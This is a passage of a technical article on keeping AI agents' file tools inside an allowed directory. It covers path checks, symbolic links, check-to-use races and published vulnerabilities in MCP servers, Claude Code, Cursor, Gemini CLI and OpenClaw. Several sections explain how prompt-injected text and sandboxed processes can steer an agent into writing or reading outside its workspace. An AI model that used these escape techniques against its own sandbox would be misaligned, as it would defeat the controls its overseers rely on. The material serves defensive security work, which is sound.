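# Secure file operations for AI agents: staying inside a directory, atomic writes and safe archive extraction

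## Path names, links and what an agent's file tools must guarantee

Secure file operations read, write and unpack files while confining a program's effects to the places its user intended, even when an untrusted person can influence the file names. The problem is decades old, but AI agents have made it more urgent because they routinely take file names from a language model.

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug will search a project, read some source files, edit a few of them and run the tests. The model itself only produces text. To change a file, it outputs a request with a tool's name and some arguments, and ordinary code makes the change. A file tool is the code that reads, writes, edits, moves, deletes or unpacks files in response to these requests.

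Some agents have file tools built in. Others get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It is now widely used, with close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits, according to the maintainers' July announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tools come from an MCP server, a separate program that can run on the user's own machine or remotely. The server publishes each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and the model chooses from the published tools. A file tool's arguments nearly always include a path, a string such as `notes/today.txt`.

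### Why the path is untrusted

The model composes that string from everything in its context, which includes the user's request and any web pages, repository files and messages the agent has read. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, point out that whoever controls any of this text can influence the agent without touching its code, since a model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands. They cite an incident from early 2025 that, in their account, did not depend on a bug in either of the tools involved. Attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories, a developer's assistant read one of them, and its text led the assistant to call a second tool that sent out data from private repositories.

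A file tool has to check every path as untrusted input, even when the user is the only person typing. Models also get paths wrong when there is no attacker, and the same checks catch those mistakes.

The draft Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls. It also recommends that a human be able to refuse any tool call. Human review is a weaker safeguard for files than it seems, because the approval prompt shows only the text of a path, which may not reveal where the path leads.

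### From a path to a file

Suppose an agent may work only on the project in `/work/app`. That directory is the agent's root, which means its file operations must stay inside that directory and its subdirectories. (In Unix, "root" also means the top directory, `/`, and the superuser, the account with full privileges.) `/work` also contains another directory, which the agent should not access.

```
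/work
├── app                the root
│   └── notes
│       └── today.txt
└── app_secrets        outside the root
    └── key.txt
```

The model asks to write `notes/today.txt`, and the tool joins this to the root to get `/work/app/notes/today.txt`. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* sets out how the kernel, the core of the operating system, finds the file:

1. It picks a starting directory. For a path that begins with `/`, an absolute path, this is the top directory. For a relative path it is the process's current working directory, or a directory that the program has already opened and passes along.
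2. It looks up the next component, meaning the next stretch of text between slashes, in the directory it has reached. If the entry is a directory, the kernel moves there and carries on, so it passes through `work`, `app` and `notes` in turn.
3. If the entry is a symbolic link, it first resolves the path stored in the link, and continues from wherever that leads.
4. It looks up the last component in much the same way, except that a missing entry need not be an error, since the program may be about to create the file.

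None of these steps compares the current position with `/work/app`. Only the tool's own code treats that directory as the root, so a lookup that leaves it succeeds like any other.

The simplest way out of the root is the component `..`, which stands for the parent directory. From the root, `../app_secrets/key.txt` goes up to `/work` and then down into the sibling directory `app_secrets`. An absolute path such as `/work/app_secrets/key.txt` doesn't need `..`, because it begins at the top of the filesystem regardless of the tool's starting directory.

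Symbolic links can make `..` lead somewhere unexpected. If `/work/app/notes` is a symbolic link to `/work/app_secrets/old`, then `/work/app/notes/..` is `/work/app_secrets`, although the text of the path suggests `/work/app`. Operating systems also handle `..` differently. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), which presents safer file functions for the Go programming language, gives the example of `a/../b`. Unix follows any link in `a` before going up, while Windows opens `b`, even if `a` does not exist. Simplifying a path as text can therefore give a different result from looking it up on disk. The canonical path, which is the absolute path left after resolving every `..` and symbolic link, depends on what is on the disk at that moment.

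### Links, mount points and handles

A symbolic link is a directory entry that holds another path, which the system follows during lookup. According to the manual page *symlink(7)*, nearly every system call (a program's request to the kernel) follows links in the directory part of a path. Whether a link in the last component is followed depends on the call. Opening a file normally follows the link, whereas renaming or deleting acts on the link itself. Linux stops after 40 links in a single lookup, which prevents endless loops but doesn't keep an agent inside its directory, because a single link can lead outside. If `notes` points to `/work/app_secrets`, a request to write `notes/today.txt` puts the file in the secrets directory.

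A symbolic link can point to a file that does not exist. If `today.txt` is a link to a file outside the root that nobody has created yet, a tool's check for whether `today.txt` exists will return false, and an ordinary create operation will then create the file outside the root.

Hard links are harder to spot. A hard link is a second, equal name for the same stored file, with no path to follow, so resolving links does not reveal it. If `notes/today.txt` and `/work/app_secrets/key.txt` are two names for one file, the canonical path of the first is still inside the root, yet writing to it in place changes the key. The possible damage is limited because a hard link cannot refer to a directory or to a file on a different file system.

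Mount points are places where the system attaches another file system to the directory tree. Path lookup crosses them without warning, and a bind mount can make an existing directory appear a second time somewhere else, including inside the root. Creating a bind mount takes superuser privileges, so Neil leaves mounts outside what the Go functions defend against. That seems fair, since anyone who can mount directories at will has easier ways to do harm. The magic links in `/proc`, a directory of live information about running processes, lead straight to an object that the kernel holds open, without going through an ordinary path. Attackers have used them in past exploits.

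All of these complications come from names. A program can avoid many of them by using a handle, which is an open reference to a particular file or directory (a file descriptor on Unix). A program that uses the path `notes/today.txt` twice makes two lookups, which may reach two different files. If it opens the file once and keeps the handle, it continues to work with that file whatever happens to the name. This also applies to directories. In Go's version on Unix, the handle to the root keeps tracking that directory even if someone renames it.

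A handle keeps referring to the same file, but the file's contents can change. *Secure file operations*, part of the documentation for the OpenClaw agent, warns that another process can still modify a file in place while the agent reads it through a handle.

### Whose permissions apply

Operating system permissions are not enough to stop this. The kernel checks permissions at every step of a lookup, but it checks them for the user account that the process runs under. A file tool normally runs as the person who started the agent, so if that person can read `/work/app_secrets`, the tool can too. The checks don't take into account whether a web page suggested the path. A tool running as the superuser bypasses the permission checks.

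Only the tool's own checks or a sandbox can then keep the agent in its directory. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a whole process, whatever its code tries to do.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client can send a server a list of "roots", directories that are meant to bound its file operations. MCP's *Provide roots*, a page for developers, describes these boundaries as advisory. The server still reaches the file system with its own permissions, and the development kit does not enforce the list on the client or the server. Under the specification, servers "SHOULD" respect root boundaries, which is weaker than a requirement. The July 2026 revision deprecated roots without adding a replacement, although they will keep working for at least twelve months. Developers now pass paths as tool arguments or put fixed directories in the server's configuration. Only the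 configuration is suitable for setting the root itself, because the model writes the tool arguments and could choose its own boundary.

### Three guarantees

A file tool must first guarantee that every operation stays inside the root. This applies to reads as well as writes, because leaking a key is as bad as overwriting one. It also applies to deletions and to both the source and destination of a move.

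The second guarantee is that nobody ever finds a file half-written. The simplest way to save `notes/today.txt` is to empty it and write the new text into it, but an editor or another agent that opens the file before the write finishes gets an empty or partial version. If the tool crashes midway, the partial version stays. This can happen without an attacker. Atomic replacement prevents it by swapping a new file in for the old one, so that every reader sees either all of the old version or all of the new. Whether the new file survives a power cut is a separate question, called durability.

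The third guarantee is that both rules also apply when unpacking an archive. A ZIP or TAR file is a series of entries, each with its own name, type and data, all chosen by whoever made the archive. One request to unpack can turn into thousands of writes to paths that neither the model nor the user has seen. An extractor that uses those names without checking them is vulnerable to Zip Slip, in which an entry's name makes the extractor write outside the target directory.

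OpenClaw uses one library, fs-safe, to keep file operations inside a directory, write files atomically and extract archives safely. Its developers describe the library as a guardrail for trusted code that receives untrusted path names, and say it is not a sandbox.

### Three levels of attacker

How much machinery a tool needs depends on what an attacker can do besides putting text in front of the model.

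Some attackers control only the path string. They can try `..` or an absolute path, but they cannot change anything on the disk. *CWE-22*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, describes programs that build a path from outside input and fail to stop it from leading out of a restricted directory. The entry lists this weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products, and it has been on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses every year from 2019 to 2025. Neil judges that checking the path before use can be enough against these attackers. The check must be careful and allow for links that a developer put in the root for innocent reasons.

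Other attackers can also create files and links inside the root. An agent may give them this ability during ordinary work, since an archive can contain a symbolic link followed by a file whose name passes through it, and Git repositories can also contain symbolic links. A path can then look harmless as a string and still lead outside the root. MITRE's *CWE-59* covers this weakness, in which a program opens a file by name without preventing that name from being a link to something else. The entry includes hard links, and one of its recorded cases is a program that checked for symbolic links but was still vulnerable to hard links. The defence is to work out the canonical path before comparing it with the root, and to test for hard links separately. If nothing else is changing the files, the result of the check still holds when the tool opens the file.

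The most capable attackers also have a process running at the same time as the tool, perhaps a build script from a repository that the agent is testing. Such a process can wait until the tool has approved `notes/today.txt` and then replace `notes` with a link. This is a check-to-use race, in which the file system changes between the time a path is checked and the time it is used. MITRE's general entry for it is *CWE-367*. More careful checking does not prevent the race, because the check and the use each look up the name, and nothing guarantees that it leads to the same file both times. The tool needs handle-relative lookup, which starts from an open directory handle instead of a full path name and can refuse links along the way. An agent that runs several tool calls in parallel may cause the same race without any outside process.

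Careful lookup protects files only when the tool can reach them and the attacker's process cannot, as when code in a container shares one directory with a tool outside it. A hostile process that runs under the same account as the file tool, with no sandbox, can open `/work/app_secrets/key.txt` directly, without having to win a race. For hostile users on the same machine, OpenClaw advises against relying on the library alone and recommends separate operating-system accounts, separate machines or a sandbox.

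## Checking the path before opening it

A file tool can check a path in two ways before opening it. A text check works only on the characters of the path. A canonical-path check resolves the path on disk, then compares the result with the root. Both checks are short, but agent developers have repeatedly made the same few mistakes in them.

### The text check

The `path_security` module in the Model Context Protocol's official Python development kit contains a version of each. Its text check splits the path at every slash or backslash and counts depth. An ordinary component adds one, `..` subtracts one, and the check rejects the path if the count falls below zero. It accepts `a/../b`, where the count goes to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again, but rejects `a/../../b`. A name such as `1.0..2.0` passes, because two dots mean the parent directory only when they make up a whole component. A tool that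 searches for two dots anywhere in the string will wrongly reject that name.

Absolute paths need their own test. In Python, joining `/data` and `/etc/passwd` gives `/etc/passwd`, because an absolute second part silently replaces the first.

The text check never touches the disk, which makes it fast but means that it cannot detect symbolic links.

### The canonical-path check

The module's stronger function, `safe_join`, does look at the disk:

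1. It resolves the root itself to a canonical path.
2. It refuses any part of the request that is absolute or contains a null byte, a character that no path can hold.
3. It joins the request to the root and resolves the result, following any links.
4. It accepts the result only if that is the root or something beneath it, and returns the resolved path for the caller to open.

Step 1 is easy to forget, but on macOS `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a tool that compares resolved paths with an unresolved root under `/tmp` rejects every file under that root. The return value in step 4 matters because a caller that opens the original string instead makes the system follow the links a second time. Even the resolved path is open to a race between the check and the use, according to the module's documentation.

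### The containment rule

Step 4 needs an exact definition of "beneath". Let *r* be the canonical path of the root and *p* the canonical path of the requested file. The tool should accept *p* only if *p* equals *r* or begins with *r* followed by a separator.

The separator is the part that developers leave out. With `/work/app` as the root, the two versions of the test give these results:

| Canonical path | Begins with `/work/app` | Equals `/work/app` or begins with `/work/app/` |
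|---|---|---|
| `/work/app` | accept | accept |
| `/work/app/notes/today.txt` | accept | accept |
| `/work/app_secrets/key.txt` | **accept** | refuse |
| `/work/other/key.txt` | refuse | refuse |

In the third row, the first nine characters of the path match the root, although `app_secrets` is a different directory. Adding the separator forces the match to end where a path component ends.

The rule fails when the root is `/`. Adding a separator gives `//`, which no canonical path begins with, so the tool would refuse every path. Windows drive roots such as `C:\` have the same problem, so the code needs a special case for both.

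Programmers have long known that the bare prefix test is flawed. The Go programming language has a library function, `HasPrefix`, that performs this test, but a comment in its source code says not to use it because it "does not respect path boundaries". In *path/filepath*, a thread on Go's issue tracker, dsnet (2016) wrote that the function had been semi-deprecated since 2012.

### Anthropic's Filesystem server

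Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server used the same test until July 2025. This server gives an agent tools to read, write and list files inside directories that the user names in its configuration. A function called `validatePath` checked every path. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in that function.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110 (CVE is the public numbering scheme for software vulnerabilities), was the missing separator. The function converted the requested path to an absolute, normalised one, then tested whether it started with the name of an allowed directory. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on a security blog, reports finding the same flaw independently and gives an example. A user who allowed `/mnt/finance/data` also gave the agent access to `/mnt/finance/data-archived`, without anyone having to plant anything.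 But the flaw only exposed neighbouring directories whose names began with the allowed directory's name, and many machines would have few or none.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, opened up the rest of the disk. After the prefix test, the function resolved symbolic links and ran the comparison again on the result. In outline, the code went like this:

```
try:
    real = resolve(path)
    if real is outside the allowed directories:
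        raise "access denied"
    return real
on any error:
    # meant for new files, which cannot be resolved yet
    if resolve(parent of path) is inside the allowed directories:
        return path
```

Suppose the root is `/work/app` and it contains `draft.txt`, a link to a file in someone's home directory. The function resolves the link, finds that the target is outside the root and raises an "access denied" error. It raises this error inside the `try` block, so the error branch catches it. That branch then checks the link's parent directory, `/work/app`, and approves the original path. The server opens `draft.txt`, and the system follows the link out of the root.

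The check correctly detected the bad link, but the error branch then discarded the result. Fixing the prefix test alone would not have helped, because the link could sit directly inside an allowed directory. Beber used the flaw to read a protected system file and then to write a file that macOS acts on at login, which made it possible to run programs.

During these tests Claude, the model using the server, noticed that a directory it had accessed did not match its list of allowed directories and said this might be a security vulnerability. The server had already carried out the request by then.

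Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released version 2025.7.1, which fixes both, on 1 July. Under the older numbering scheme, the public records list slightly different first safe versions. In OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) gives 0.6.3 for the prefix flaw, while *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4 for the link flaw.

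According to the security company Miggo's analysis of the patch, Anthropic replaced the prefix test with a new function, `isPathWithinAllowedDirectories`. A third-party project listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, includes a function with the same name that follows the containment rule above, with the special cases for `/` and drive roots. Anthropic also changed the server to create new files in a mode that fails if the name already exists, even as a link, and to replace an existing file by renaming a finished temporary file over it. Both changes were aimed at check-to-use races, but the first also helps with new files.

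### Files that do not exist yet

The faulty error branch was there because a tool often has to create a file, and the usual function for finding a canonical path fails when the file doesn't exist. The tool still has to decide whether the new file would be inside the root.

At a minimum, the fallback should run only when the error is "does not exist". A file server written in Go, whose code is also on Glama, checks the parent directory only in that case. If resolving the path fails for any other reason, it returns the error.

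Checking the parent directory is still not enough. A link inside the root can point to a file outside it that does not exist yet. Resolving that link gives the same "does not exist" error as an unused name, and the link's parent directory is inside the root, so the check passes and the write escapes. OSV's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026) describes this flaw in OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.25, where only the first write escaped. The next version resolved the missing target's location and applied the containment rule there, while still allowing links that stay inside the workspace.

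A parent directory can also be missing or be a link itself. OpenClaw had a related flaw in the code that controls which host directories a sandbox may use. According to GitLab's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026), a path could get past the list of allowed directories if it contained a linked parent followed by a name that did not exist.

A procedure that covers all of these cases looks like this:

1. Try to resolve the whole path. If that works, apply the containment rule to the result.
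2. If it fails for any reason except a missing file or directory, refuse the request.
3. If something is missing, inspect the last component without following it. If it is a link, read the path stored in it and start again from there, with a limit on the number of links.
4. Otherwise set the last component aside and repeat with its parent, until some directory resolves.
5. Add the components set aside to that directory's canonical path, and apply the containment rule to the whole.

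Google's developers needed several attempts to get this check right in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. An early change stopped the agent from reading through links that led outside its workspace, but it did not fully resolve paths to missing files, so the agent could still write through such links. scidomino (2025) proposed a fix in August. Google's automated code reviewer reported that the new code made a wrong assumption about the error it received and so left the vulnerability open. It suggested resolving the parent directories one by one instead.

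Seven months later the same project had the opposite problem. Adib234 (2026), in *fix(core): resolve symlinks for non-existent paths during validation*, found that Gemini CLI would not create a legitimate new file in a linked directory. Because the file did not exist yet, the code could not resolve its path, so it compared the unresolved path with a fully resolved directory. The fix resolves the nearest existing parent and then adds back the rest of the path. False refusals like this one also matter for security because users who keep running into them may widen the allowed directories or turn off the check.

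### The same mistakes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar prefix flaw, CVE-2025-54794, which Beber also reported. OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (4 August 2025) explains that the agent matched prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a directory whose name began with that of the agent's working directory, and a way to put untrusted text into the model's context. Version 0.2.111 fixed the flaw.

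The next flaw was in deny rules, which users set to forbid access to particular files. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (3 October 2025) says that Claude Code did not account for symbolic links when it applied these rules, so it could still open a denied file through a link that pointed to it. Version 1.0.120 fixed this flaw.

Deny rules are harder to enforce than a root because the tool allows any path that doesn't match them. An unexpected spelling of a forbidden file's path therefore gets through, whereas a check against the root would usually refuse it. To prevent this, the developer has to think of every other name the file could have, including hard links. Keeping secrets outside the root is safer than denying access to them inside it.

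Some tools do the right steps in the wrong order. According to GCVE's *GHSA-77JM-6QR9-XF3J* (2026), an MCP server called filesystem-mcp validated the path first and followed links only later, when it read the file. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25408 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes a subtler case in OpenClaw from March 2026. Some of its checks validated a path that began with `@`, but the code that opened the file treated that prefix differently, so the program checked one path and opened another. The flaw affected only a non-default configuration. In both programs, the remedy is to resolve home directory shortcuts, special prefixes and links first, then check the resulting path, then open exactly that path. Other developers have skipped the resolving step entirely. Wiz's *GhostApproval* (2026) describes an AI coding tool that wrote through a link leading outside its workspace.

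### One file, several spellings

All the examples so far assume that two different strings, once resolved, mean two different files. On Windows and macOS that often isn't true.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks the user for confirmation before the agent changes certain configuration files, including `.cursor/mcp.json`, which can make the editor start an MCP server. Lakera, a security company whose researcher Brett Gustafson found a flaw in this check, explains that the editor's comparison of file names was case-sensitive, whereas Windows and macOS ignore case by default. If the agent wrote to the same name with different capitals, the editor treated it as an ordinary new file and skipped the prompt, but the operating system opened the protected file. An attacker could therefore plant text that changed what the editor ran. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-59944 (GCVE-0-2025-59944)* (2025)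 lists versions 1.6.23 and below as affected. Version 1.7 normalises the path and ignores case in the comparison.

Ignoring case is the right fix for a deny rule, but not for every path check. On a typical Linux system, `/work/app` and `/work/App` are separate directories, and a containment test that ignored case would accept the second as the first. The comparison has to follow the case rules of the file system that the files are on. If both files exist, a tool can instead use the operating system to check whether the two names refer to the same file.

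Accented letters cause a similar problem. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a combining accent. Apple's current file system treats the two forms as the same name, while most Linux file systems treat them as different.

Windows adds several more complications, most of which Microsoft's *Naming Files, Paths, and Namespaces* documents:

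- **Drive-relative paths.** `C:tmp.txt`, without a backslash after the colon, means a file in whatever directory is current on drive C. A path that starts with a single backslash begins at the top of the current drive. Go's function for recognising absolute paths returns false for `\foo`, as Neil points out, so a tool that only refuses absolute paths would let it through.
- **Device names.** `NUL`, `COM1` and about two dozen other names refer to devices in every directory. Microsoft treats `NUL.txt` as equivalent to `NUL`, so a tool that saves a file under that name may lose the data. The list even includes `COM¹`, with a superscript digit.
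- **Short names.** Windows may give a file with a long name a second, eight-character name containing a tilde. It works as an alias, although no link exists.
- **Trailing characters.** Windows can drop dots and spaces from the end of a name, so the name that a tool checks may not be the one that Windows opens.
- **Network shares.** A path that begins with two backslashes can name another computer. Resolving it may already mean contacting that computer, so the tool should refuse it before any lookup. OpenClaw rejects every share except the root's own, even if the path might lead back inside. It ignores case when it compares host names, but does not accept Unicode lookalikes as the same host.

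Two special prefixes make this worse. `\\?\` turns off most of the usual path processing, and `\\.\` gives access to devices. OpenClaw's documentation warns that removing these prefixes to tidy up a path can change which host or device Windows reaches.

### Go's IsLocal and Localize

Few developers will get all of this right by hand, so it makes sense to use a library function. Go has had one called `IsLocal` since version 1.20. It returns true only if a path is not empty, is not absolute, does not lead outside its starting directory and, on Windows, is not a reserved device name. According to the reference documentation, *package filepath*, joining such a path to a base directory always gives a path inside that base, but the function checks only the text of the path and ignores symbolic links.

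On Windows, Go's `IsLocal` rejects any path that starts with a separator or contains a colon, which rules out drive-relative paths and network shares. Some versions of Windows reserve device names with an extension and others do not, so for those names the function queries the copy of Windows it is running on.

`Localize`, added in Go 1.23, converts a path written with forward slashes into the local form, so `notes/today.txt` becomes `notes\today.txt` on Windows. It returns an error for any path it cannot convert safely, such as one containing a backslash, which is an ordinary character in a Unix file name but a separator on Windows. Neil recommends that programs use one of these two functions on almost any path that an attacker might influence.

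Even Go's developers have had to correct their handling of these names. An issue on "insecure parsing of Windows paths" in *path/filepath* led to security fixes, which they also backported to Go 1.20 and 1.21.

### When a text check is enough

A text check is sufficient if no untrusted party can change the directory tree and the tree contains no links to places the agent should not go. An MCP server that offers a documentation folder that only its operator edits meets both conditions. The operator can look for links once, before starting the server, and the server can then check each requested path with `IsLocal` or its equivalent.

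Coding agents rarely meet the first condition because the repositories and archives they handle can bring links into the root. They need the canonical-path check and a separate test for hard links. Both checks are reliable only while no other process is changing the tree.

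## When the file system changes between check and use

Suppose a file tool makes none of these mistakes, but another process is changing the directory tree while it works. The root is still `/work/app`, and the model asks to write `notes/today.txt`. A check-to-use race then goes like this:

| Time | File tool | Other process | Where `/work/app/notes/today.txt` leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Resolves the path, applies the containment rule and accepts | | A file inside the root |
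| Between | Prepares the write | Replaces `notes` with a link to `/work/app_secrets` | `/work/app_secrets/today.txt` |
| T2 | Opens the same path and writes | | `/work/app_secrets/today.txt` |

The check's result was correct at T1 but out of date by T2, even though the path string was the same. Opening the canonical path that the check returned does not help. That path contained no links at T1, but the swap has since replaced one of its directories with a link.

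The gap between check and use may last only a fraction of a millisecond, but the tool can't guarantee an upper limit because the operating system may pause the tool at any point and run something else. Many agents also use asynchronous file functions, which let other work run while the agent waits for each result.

GitHub's *Potential file system race condition*, a rule for its code scanner, describes the simplest version of the problem. A program checks whether a file exists in a shared temporary directory and writes the file if it doesn't. Another user can create a file with that name between the check and the write. The fix is a single call that creates the file only if the name is free and returns a handle, which the program then uses for the write. The kernel checks the name and creates the file in one step, so no one else can create the file in between. GitHub advises using handles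 instead of file names whenever possible.

This works well when the program only needs to check whether one name is taken. Staying inside a root directory is harder because it depends on every directory along the path.

### Why protecting the last component is not enough

On Unix, a program can open a file with the `O_NOFOLLOW` flag, which makes the call fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link. This stops an attacker who replaces `today.txt` itself with a link, but it doesn't prevent the race in the table. At T2 the kernel looks up `work`, `app`, `notes` and `today.txt` in turn. It follows the link at `notes`, because the flag applies only to the last component, and arrives in the secrets directory. The call then succeeds because `today.txt` in that directory is either an ordinary file or an unused name.

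Other common precautions have the same limit. Creating a file only if its name is free protects only that name. Renaming a finished temporary file over `today.txt` replaces a link instead of following it, but the kernel still looks up the directory that contains `today.txt` by path. Anthropic added both precautions to its Filesystem server in July 2025, but on their own they don't protect the parent directories.

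A tool could also check `work`, `app` and `notes` one at a time to confirm that each is a real directory, but any of them could still be replaced after its check and before the tool uses the path.

### Two sets of permissions in one agent

An attacker benefits from winning this race only if the file tool can reach files that the attacker's own process cannot. The classic Unix case was a program that ran as the superuser on behalf of an ordinary user. Coding agents now have the same arrangement, usually for good reasons.

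Claude Code, for example, handles shell commands and file edits differently, as Jha describes in *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, a report from the security company CodeAnt AI. Shell commands and the processes they start can run in a sandbox, which on macOS lets them write only to the workspace (Claude Code's name for the root) and a few other permitted places. The built-in Edit tool runs outside the sandbox, in the agent's main process, with all the user's file permissions. The agent's own permission check keeps it in the workspace. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code approves edits inside the workspace without asking the user.

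The division lets an agent run untrusted tests under tight limits and still apply its own changes to the project. But the tests and the Edit tool use the same directory tree, so a sandboxed test script can rearrange directories that the Edit tool is about to pass through. The script can also influence which file the tool writes, because the model reads the test's error messages and acts on them. If the script changes a directory between the tool's path check and its write, it can make the tool write to a file that the sandbox stops the script from writing itself.

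### CVE-2026-39861: a link planted in advance

Exploiting the first of two Claude Code flaws of this kind required no precise timing. According to *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, which NIST published in the US government's vulnerability database on 20 April 2026, the sandbox let a process create a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside it. When Claude Code later wrote to a path that passed through the link, its unsandboxed process followed the link and wrote outside the workspace without asking the user.

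The attack needed both processes. The sandboxed command could create the link but not write through it, and the main process would not have written outside the workspace without permission. An attacker also needed to get untrusted text into the model's context, so that the agent would run the command that created the link.

NIST lists the flaw under path traversal and link following, not under races. That seems right because the link could be in the workspace for an hour before the write, so checking the canonical path just before writing should have caught it.

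GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) credits a researcher called philts with reporting the flaw and gives 2.1.64 as the first safe version. GitLab scores the flaw 10 out of 10, while NIST's entry lists GitHub's score of 7.7. The two scores use different versions of the scoring system, and GitLab also assumes that the attack requires no action from the user. The lower score looks more realistic, because somebody has to be running the agent on the attacker's material.

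### The parent-directory race in Claude Code

By version 2.1.217, Claude Code was resolving the path before an edit and then checking the result a second time. On 22 July 2026 CodeAnt reported to Anthropic that this was still not enough on macOS. From the program's code, Jha reconstructed the order of operations:

1. While deciding whether to allow the edit, Claude Code resolved the path and found that it led inside the workspace.
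2. Later it resolved the path again and compared the results.
3. It created any missing parent directories, using an asynchronous call.
4. It wrote the new content to a temporary file.
5. It moved the temporary file over the target, which it again located by path.

The last check was in step 2, and the three steps after it all depended on the path. If a process in the sandbox replaced a parent directory with a link during step 3, the remaining steps operated wherever the link pointed. The process only changed a directory entry in the workspace, which the sandbox allowed, and never touched the outside file itself. Claude Code refused links in the last component of the path, but the swapped directory was further up.

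Step 3 also made the attack easy to time. Any process in the workspace can see a new directory appear, and this one appeared after the last check had finished.

Anthropic asked for a realistic way to trigger the race, since an attacker doesn't normally choose which files Claude edits. CodeAnt described an ordinary request in which a developer opens an untrusted repository and asks Claude to run the tests and fix whatever fails. One test reports a missing file at a path that appears to be inside the repository, and Claude creates the file. Anthropic confirmed the behaviour on 24 July and rated it high severity, at 7.7.

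CodeAnt compared five cases to show that the swap, and nothing else, was responsible:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| The Edit tool is asked directly to change a file outside the workspace | Claude Code refuses |
| The sandboxed process tries to write to that file itself | The operating system refuses |
| The Edit tool writes to the prepared path, with no swap | Only the file inside the workspace changes |
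| The same edit, with the directory swapped after the last check | The outside file changes, and Claude Code records no permission denials |
| The swapped edit hits source code in a neighbouring project that a development tool is watching | The tool runs the altered code outside the sandbox |

The first two cases show that both defences worked against a direct attack. The third rules out the path itself as the cause.

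Both the overwrite and the code execution succeeded in all three runs, but that is a small sample. An attacker who wins the race only 37% of the time would still win three in a row about once in twenty tries. The order of operations is better evidence than the count, because it should let the attacker win nearly every time. CodeAnt also used a scripted stand-in for the model, so the runs don't show how often a real model would create the file that the failing test calls for.

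Jha says the flaw let an attacker overwrite any file the user could write to, but running code also required another program, such as a development server that reloads changed files, to load the altered file. The built-in Write tool had the same order of operations, but CodeAnt demonstrated the attack only with Edit.

### The proposed repair and the fixed version

Jha proposes handle-relative lookup as the fix. Claude Code would open the workspace directory once, keep its handle, and open each subdirectory relative to its parent's handle, refusing links. It would also create missing directories, write the temporary file and make the final move relative to these handles. If it had to reopen a directory after an asynchronous step, it would compare the system's device and file numbers to confirm that the directory was the same before using it. Every tool that changes files would share this code.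 Jha also recommends a regression test that forces the swap after the permission decision and checks that the outside file is unchanged.

In the meantime, Jha advised users to approve each edit themselves when working with untrusted code. This lets them stop a strange request, but it doesn't fix the race. The prompt shows a path inside the workspace, as the user expects. If the tool resolves the path before showing the prompt and doesn't check it again, waiting for an answer lengthens the gap between check and use.

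Anthropic had not publicly confirmed a fix when Jha's report came out. *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026), a summary of the release notes, lists one in version 2.1.251 (28 August). Before that version, the Read, Write and Edit tools could follow links that someone had swapped into the working directory after the permission check. The fix therefore covers more than CodeAnt had demonstrated, including reads, which could leak secrets.

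The flaw is probably CVE-2026-88968. *Claude Code below 2.1.251* (rulestack, 2026), a post on a site for developers, uses that number for a flaw that let sandboxed code send an edit outside the workspace on macOS. The tool, platform and effect match CodeAnt's finding, and the version CodeAnt tested is in the affected range, but Jha's report gives no CVE number.

Version 2.1.251 also fixed a related weakness in how Claude Code creates the files where it saves shell command output, and how it reads them back later. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* (2026) lists a change on 28 August that prevents sandboxed commands from redirecting or replacing these files. Three days later, Anthropic fixed a side effect that made shell commands fail on some Macs, with an error that the directory for these files had been moved or linked. Stricter checks can wrongly flag an unusual but harmless setup as an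 attack, just as Gemini CLI's path check did with linked directories.

CodeAnt had reported another, easily confused Claude Code sandbox escape on macOS four days before this one. Sood explains in *Claude Code Sandbox Escape on macOS* that Claude Code made its sandbox rules too broad by treating asterisks in a directory's real name as wildcards. Nothing changed between check and use, so handle-relative lookup in the Edit tool would not have helped.

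### Three races in OpenClaw

It is hard to remove a race from every operation. OpenClaw's developers, for example, fixed three races in releases spanning about six weeks, from 2026.3.11 to 2026.4.22.

The advisory *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6* describes the first of these flaws. Earlier work had secured the remove, rename and create-directory operations, but not the last step of writing a file. OpenClaw checked the destination once more and then moved the finished file to the original, unprotected path. Code in the sandbox could change a parent directory between the check and the move. The fix tied the move to the parent directory's canonical location.

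Version 2026.3.31 fixed the second flaw. According to *CVE-2026-41338*, an entry in the security company Mondoo's vulnerability database, OpenClaw already had handle-based defences, but an attacker could get around them because three operations still checked first and acted afterwards. The earlier work was supposed to have secured two of these operations, remove and create-directory.

The third vulnerability, CVE-2026-44112, also affected file writes. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44112*, an attacker could swap symbolic links to redirect writes through OpenClaw's OpenShell sandbox outside the intended directory. Version 2026.4.22 fixed it.

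The last two have severity scores of 4.3 and 8.4, partly because the first was scored as a difficult attack and the second was not. Scoring a race condition requires guessing how hard it is to exploit, and the guess often overestimates the difficulty.

### Checking more than once

If one check leaves a gap, a natural response is to check again. Claude Code did this in step 2, and OpenClaw did it before its final move. Drew Dean and Alan Hu made a serious argument for this approach in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2004).

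A Unix program that runs as the superuser may need to open files for an ordinary user. It calls `access` to check whether the user may open a file, then calls `open`. An attacker can point a link at a harmless file for the first call and at a secret one for the second.

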